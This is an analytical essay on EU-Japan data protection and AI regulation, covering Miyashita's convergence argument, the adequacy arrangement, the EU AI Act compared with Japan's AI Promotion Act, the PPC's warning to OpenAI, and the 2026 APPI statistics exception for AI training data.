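Miyashita describes the outcome as convergence. He writes that adequacy requires protection that reflects the essence of the EU's philosophy of data protection, not a "carbon copy" of European law. In his view, the procedure should let both sides recognise that their philosophies have come closer, and should not be treated as a mere convenience for business.

Miyashita (2020) makes a philosophical argument in "Human-centric Data Protection Laws and Policies", published online in *Computer Law & Security Review* in October 2020. He admits that Japan's data protection laws contain no concept equivalent to human dignity, but argues that Japanese social norms still support a human-centred approach and that Japan's AI guidelines reflect it. He says that the basic idea of how humans should relate to machines is universal, although laws are local.

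Other scholars doubt that the two sides share a purpose. Makoto Otsuka (大塚誠), in *プライバシーと個人情報の保護*, describes them with the Japanese expression for people who sleep in the same bed but dream different dreams. Wang thinks that Japan wanted the decision mainly for economic reasons and kept its domestic reforms small by applying many of the new duties only to European data. South Korea instead changed its law for all personal data. 加藤 (2017), in *EU個人データ保護法における十分性審査と日本の対応*, had gone further and called for a departure from the EU's "data protection imperialism".

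The term "imperialism" is hard to reconcile with the negotiations between the EU and Japan. Wang cites the American scholar Paul Schwartz, who points out that Japan chose to negotiate and obtained mutual recognition. *Data Protection in the Internet*, a Japanese report for a 2018 congress of comparative lawyers, also describes a Japanese system that drew on both European and American models and developed into a distinct one. Chambers' practitioners' guide *Data Protection & Privacy 2025* (2025) still places it closer to the European model because Japan has one comprehensive law.

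Miyashita's claim that the EU and Japan are converging is better supported for their rules than for their philosophies. The changes that the Commission welcomed in 2023 were all to Japanese law, and Japan had made the earlier changes from a list of European requirements, so the rules became more alike mostly because Japan changed its own. His evidence for a shared philosophy is social norms and voluntary guidelines, which are harder to verify than a statute.

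Miyashita himself was aware of the economic motive. The EU and Japan had negotiated a trade agreement at the same time, which left each side free to set its own level of data protection. He warned that this agreement should not lower the protection guaranteed by the adequacy decision. The two sides have since signed a protocol adding rules on cross-border data flows to the trade agreement, according to the EU-Japan Centre's *data protection*.

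### Universities and public bodies

The 2019 decision covers only transfers to businesses, so a French hospital, for example, cannot rely on it to send patient records to a Japanese national university for a joint study. The 2021 amendment made a wider decision possible by bringing public bodies and academic research under the APPI. At the end of the first review, the two sides agreed to explore one, according to *EU and Japan conclude first review of their bilateral mutual adequacy arrangement*, a statement by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

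The European Commission (2025) announced that talks had begun by April 2025. That September, its *Joint press statement by Commissioner Michael McGrath and TEZUKA Satoru* (2025) reported that the talks on academia and research had ended successfully and that those on the public sector would continue. The law does not change until the Commission amends its decision, and it is unclear whether it had done so by late 2026.

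The extension has become more urgent since Japan joined Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, in July 2026 (Times Higher Education, *Horizon Europe*, 2026). Japanese researchers can now receive its funding, and joint projects in medicine or social science often need personal data. Until an extension applies, the European partners have to use contractual clauses or another safeguard.

In 2023, the Commission proposed reviewing the arrangement every four years instead of every two, which would put the next review in 2027. The Commission will then have to consider the 2026 amendment of the APPI, which eases limits on using personal data for AI development, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026).

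## Binding AI rules in the EU, guidance in Japan, and personal data in generative AI

Miyashita has written far less about AI law than about data protection. His 2025 chapter and his post of May 2026 both deal with Europe. A search found no comment by him on the 2026 amendment of the APPI or on the PPC's 2023 warning to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. A government summary from April 2025 names eight experts who submitted views on the review that led to the amendment, and he is not among them.

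### Oversight and *contrôle*

The 2026 post compares the GDPR's right to human intervention with similar provisions in two later laws. The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, requires platforms to explain in their terms of use how they moderate content, including any human review. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

The English text of the AI Act says "human oversight", while the French says *contrôle humain*. Miyashita thinks the two phrases imply different roles for the person involved. Suppose a bank's AI system refuses a loan application and an employee reviews the result. As he reads the English text, she supervises a tool and can step in when it goes wrong, whereas in the French she runs the system and is responsible for the refusal. He finds the same difference in the clause that lets her "override" a result in English but "replace" (*remplacer*)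 it in French. He prefers the French text because it better expresses human responsibility, and he says he checked the nuance with French academics at his 2025 seminar.

This argument relies heavily on a few words. All the official language versions of EU law have equal force, and the Court of Justice resolves differences between them by looking at a law's purpose and structure. *Contrôle* can also mean a check, as at a border, which is close to "oversight". The article mainly requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and it does not settle who is liable for a wrong decision. The judgments he is also studying may support the argument better than the vocabulary does.

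Miyashita recommends a Verfassungsblog post (2025) in which Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto ask whether human involvement in EU technology law is meaningful or only symbolic. In practice, the bank employee may have a minute for each file and no good reason to disagree with the system. Calling her responsible would then shift the blame to her without giving her any control. The AI Act partly accounts for this by requiring that overseers be able to understand a system's limits and stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much.

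Miyashita treats these questions as part of digital constitutionalism. Yamamoto, in 山本 (2023), *EU の AI 規則案とデジタル立憲主義*, had already described the draft AI Act as a centrepiece of the EU's version. Miyashita adds a comparison with the United States, where some lawyers argue that regulation should be limited because source code and AI output are the developer's expression.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, as the law firm CMS (2025) notes in a comparison with Japan's law. The IAPP's *EU Digital Laws* (2026) classes it as product safety regulation. The Act governs how companies build, sell and use AI systems, while the GDPR still governs what they do with personal data. A company that trains a model on customer records therefore has to obey both.

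The act imposes more duties as the risk rises, and bans some practices outright, such as social scoring, building face recognition databases by scraping photographs from the internet, and inferring employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. Miyashita belongs to the research project on emotional AI at work, but a search found no sole-authored text in which he assesses the ban on inferring employees' emotions.

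Systems that sort job applicants or assess creditworthiness count as high-risk, as do many AI components of medical devices. Their makers must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep logs and provide for human oversight. People must be told when they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. There are no special duties for most other systems, such as spam filters.

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, like the ones behind ChatGPT. Developers must document their models, inform companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must also test them for dangers, reduce those dangers and report serious incidents.

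The bans took effect in February 2025, and the duties on general-purpose models followed in August 2025. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of those models since August 2026.

The 2024 act set 2 August 2026 as the date when the duties for most high-risk systems would begin to apply. On 19 November 2025, the day Miyashita presented his argument about human control, the Commission published its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It proposed postponing the high-risk duties until technical standards were ready, but no later than December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Human oversight, the duty at the centre of Miyashita's post, was among those the Commission wanted to delay. Whether a company must already comply in late 2026 therefore depends on what became of the proposal, not only on the date in the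 2024 act.

### Japan's AI Promotion Act and its guidelines

Japan's AI Promotion Act came fully into force on 1 September 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* classes it as a "fundamental law", the Japanese type of statute that sets out general principles. The act's purpose is partly economic. A government summary of the act cited Japan's low private investment in AI, which one index ranked twelfth in the world.

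| | EU AI Act | AI Promotion Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Companies and public bodies that make, sell or use AI in the EU, including foreign firms | Mainly the government; businesses must cooperate with its policies, and foreign firms are expected to as well |
| Banned uses | A fixed list | None |
| Consequences of a breach | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned uses | No penalties; the government can investigate, advise and publish information |
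| Who is in charge | National authorities, and the Commission for general-purpose models | AI Strategy Headquarters, under the prime minister |

A harmful use of AI in Japan may still break another law, such as the APPI, and the regulator for that law can then act.

Companies can find more concrete advice in the AI Guidelines for Business of April 2024. For transparency, for example, a company should tell people that it is using AI, how it collected the data and what the system cannot do, as far as is reasonable and technically feasible (Legal 500, 2026). The government issued guidelines under the act itself in December 2025, and its latest basic plan for national AI policy dates from July 2026.

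Kyoko Yoshinaga, a Japanese specialist in AI policy, defends this combination in the National Bureau of Asian Research's *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* (2025) and objects to foreign observers calling it "hands-off". Japan also led the Hiroshima AI Process, through which the G7 countries agreed in 2023 on eleven principles for developers of advanced AI. Such guidelines can accommodate different legal systems and are easier to revise than a statute, but they work best on companies that already want to comply.

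In *AI 規正論* (2023), Fumio Shimpo (新保) of Keio University criticised the endless trial and error with voluntary guidelines and proposed a system of conformity assessment. Companies would keep some freedom in how they met the rules, but anyone selling an AI system would in practice have to meet technical standards. The system would be based on a statute and include a new AI commission. This proposal is close to the EU's product safety approach. The AI Promotion Act, which Japan's parliament passed two years later, does not include conformity assessment.

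The constitutional scholar George Shishido took a position between these two when he told a government panel in August 2024 that Japan should combine hard and soft law. In his slides, 宍戸 (2024), *「AIのリスク」と制度的対応についての意見*, he warns that a general AI act would probably regulate too much or too little while people are still finding out what AI does. He suggests writing AI rules into the existing laws for each industry. In a University of Tokyo working paper from the same year, Ogawa (小川亮) found wide support among Japanese businesses and citizens for stricter rules where the risk is greater. The public therefore seems open to binding rules on dangerous uses.

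Miyashita's position in this debate is not clear from his texts. In 2020 he cited Japan's AI guidelines as a sign of its human-centred approach, and in 2026 he wrote with evident sympathy about binding provisions in EU law. He does not recommend or oppose an AI statute for Japan in either text.

### The PPC's warning to OpenAI

Regulators first had to deal with ChatGPT under existing data protection laws. Italy's authority ordered a temporary halt to the service on 30 March 2023 over possible GDPR breaches. It lifted the order on 28 April, after OpenAI had made changes, according to *ChatGPT等に対する各国の個人情報保護当局の対応*, a summary by Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府).

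The PPC chose a milder measure and on 2 June 2023 published *生成 AI サービスの利用に関する注意喚起等について* (個人情報保護委員会, 2023), which contains general advice on generative AI and an outline of its warning to OpenAI. The PPC told the company not to collect sensitive personal information without people's permission. It also said that OpenAI should reduce the amount of such data it gathered for machine learning and that the PPC might take further action if it had more concerns, as Deccan Herald reported. In *TMT 2025*, Hayashi, Tsuta and colleagues (2025) summarise the advice to users as a warning not to enter personal data unless this fits the purpose already given to the people concerned and the provider will not train on the data.

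Sakamaki (2023), in *Japanese privacy commission's caution about OpenAI indicates shift toward more scrutiny*, called the measure "only a slap on the hand" but noted that the PPC was the second regulator in the world to act against OpenAI. The demand was hard to meet because a developer that copies large parts of the internet will pick up reports of illnesses and arrests, and it cannot ask everyone in them for consent. Kurita (栗田), a law professor at Nagoya University, argues in *AI・機械学習と個人の権利* that a duty to identify these people and get their prior consent could make AI development prohibitively expensive. He also reports the concern that constant requests would make consent an empty formality.

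The 2026 amendment largely removes this duty for AI developers who meet its conditions. Miyashita made a similar criticism of consent in 2011, but we cannot tell from that whether he would accept what the Diet has put in its place.

### The statistics exception

The Diet passed the amendment on 10 July 2026. Watanabe, the lawyer whose newsletter reported its promulgation, explains in 渡邉 (2026), *令和8年改正個人情報保護法*, that it lets companies obtain and share data more easily and gives the PPC stronger powers against those who misuse it. The law also adds rules on children under 16 and on some biometric data.

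The statistics exception is the main change to the rules on collecting and sharing personal data. It lets a business share personal data without consent if the recipient will use the data only to produce statistics, and collect sensitive information for the same purpose if that information is already public. "Statistics" here includes AI development, provided the finished model no longer corresponds to particular individuals. In its paper of 1 October 2026 on the rules it still has to write, the PPC reasons that companies increasingly want to pool their data and that results of this kind rarely harm anyone.

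Under the old APPI, which still applies in December 2026, a hospital generally needs each patient's consent before it can give a company records with patients' names to train a cancer-detection model. The act has exceptions, including for some academic research, and the hospital can share properly anonymised data. It can also hire the company to process the records on its behalf, but the company may not use them for its own product. The PPC says that some contractors have done so anyway, and the amendment states this prohibition explicitly.

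Under the new APPI, the hospital can share the records without asking. It must agree in writing with the company that the data will be used only for statistics, and both must publish their names and a description of the project. The company may not use the records for anything else or rely on the exception to pass them on. It must have a system to keep them secure, prevent anyone from reconstructing the original data, and delete what it no longer needs.

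The hospital also may not hand over high-risk data that the project does not need and that the hospital could easily delete. Training a model on scans does not require patients' names, so the hospital should normally remove them. It might have a reason to keep them if the company has to match records of the same patient from two hospitals.

A French hospital would face a stricter test under the GDPR. It would need a legal ground for sharing the records and an exception to the general ban on using health data. The patient's explicit consent is one exception. Another covers scientific research and statistics, but it requires a basis in EU or national law and safeguards for the patients.

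The company might argue that training a model is a statistical purpose. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, rejected the general form of this argument in April 2024, because developers use statistical techniques to build a model, not to produce aggregate figures. In 高木 (2026), *CNIL's Misunderstanding of "Statistical Purposes" under the GDPR*, Hiromitsu Takagi argues that the CNIL has misread the GDPR and that creating machine learning models should count as statistical processing. If he is right, Japan's exception is closer to European law than it looks, though the GDPR would still require the legal basis and the safeguards.

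### Are the safeguards missing?

According to Watanabe's newsletter on the Diet debates, the exception became the main dispute because it covers medical histories together with names and addresses. MLex's *Japanese lawmakers clash over AI-related privacy risks in data-protection bill* reported opposition warnings that the looser rules could undermine privacy. On 17 June, the Communist member Daimon Mikishi told an upper house committee that the government should regulate by law rather than leave it to companies to prevent AI from violating human rights, according to the party's newspaper, *Akahata*. After the law passed, 湯淺 (2026) warned of greater risks of privacy violations and crime in *｢個人情報保護法改正｣でAI開発は進むが･･･"本人の同意なし"でデータ利用→高まる｢プライバシー侵害｣｢犯罪｣のリスク*.

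The exception has safeguards: the hospital has duties, patients can complain, and the act's provisions on stopping the use or sharing of data apply. But several of these protections are weaker than they first appear. In its paper, the PPC calls it "desirable" for the hospital to check and record what the company plans to make and how it will protect the data, so a hospital that fails to check does not break the law. A patient who wants to object must first find the published notice, and nobody has to send her one.

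The PPC also has yet to decide which kinds of AI development qualify and what the notices must contain. Committees in the two houses of the Diet gave the government somewhat different advice in their resolutions on the bill. In May, a lower house committee asked it not to interpret "statistics" so narrowly that the exception would lose its practical use. In July, the upper house committee asked for an "appropriate" interpretation that also protects individuals. It wanted the government to take account of the risk that a finished model might identify someone or infer sensitive facts about them, and the PPC to prioritize supervising the use of sensitive data. It also asked for clear guidance on how the exception fits with doctors' duty of confidentiality. Both committees mentioned consistency with the GDPR.

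Much therefore depends on enforcement. In BUSINESS LAWYERS's *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026), Katsuya Uga, a leading scholar of administrative law, says that foreign observers call Japanese law toothless, and that the old conditions for PPC orders were too strict. A company normally had to ignore a recommendation first, and serious harm had to be imminent. The PPC had issued only one emergency order in about twenty years. Under the bill, it will be able to issue an ordinary order when there is a risk of serious harm, and an emergency order when the harm is imminent. Uga would have dropped the prior recommendation requirement altogether, since personal data can spread across the internet while the PPC waits for a reply.

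The amendment also makes it a crime to obtain personal data for an improper purpose, and it extends the existing offence of leaking databases for profit to cover leaks made out of malice. For the first time, the PPC will be able to impose a financial penalty itself, in the form of a surcharge. Business groups opposed the surcharge during the review (新保, *個人情報保護法の制度的課題と令和 7 年改正に向けた考察*), and Uga calls the result limited. The PPC's reform plan based the surcharge on what a company gained from a serious violation, not on its turnover as in the GDPR.

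Some of the penalty provisions take effect on 17 January 2027, according to Watanabe, and the government must bring most of the rest into force by July 2028. Uga regrets that the Diet left out group litigation, which would have let consumer organisations sue over violations of the act. Patients whose records a company misuses will have to bring their own claims, and they have little reason to do so, since each claimant in one of the Benesse cases won ¥2,000.
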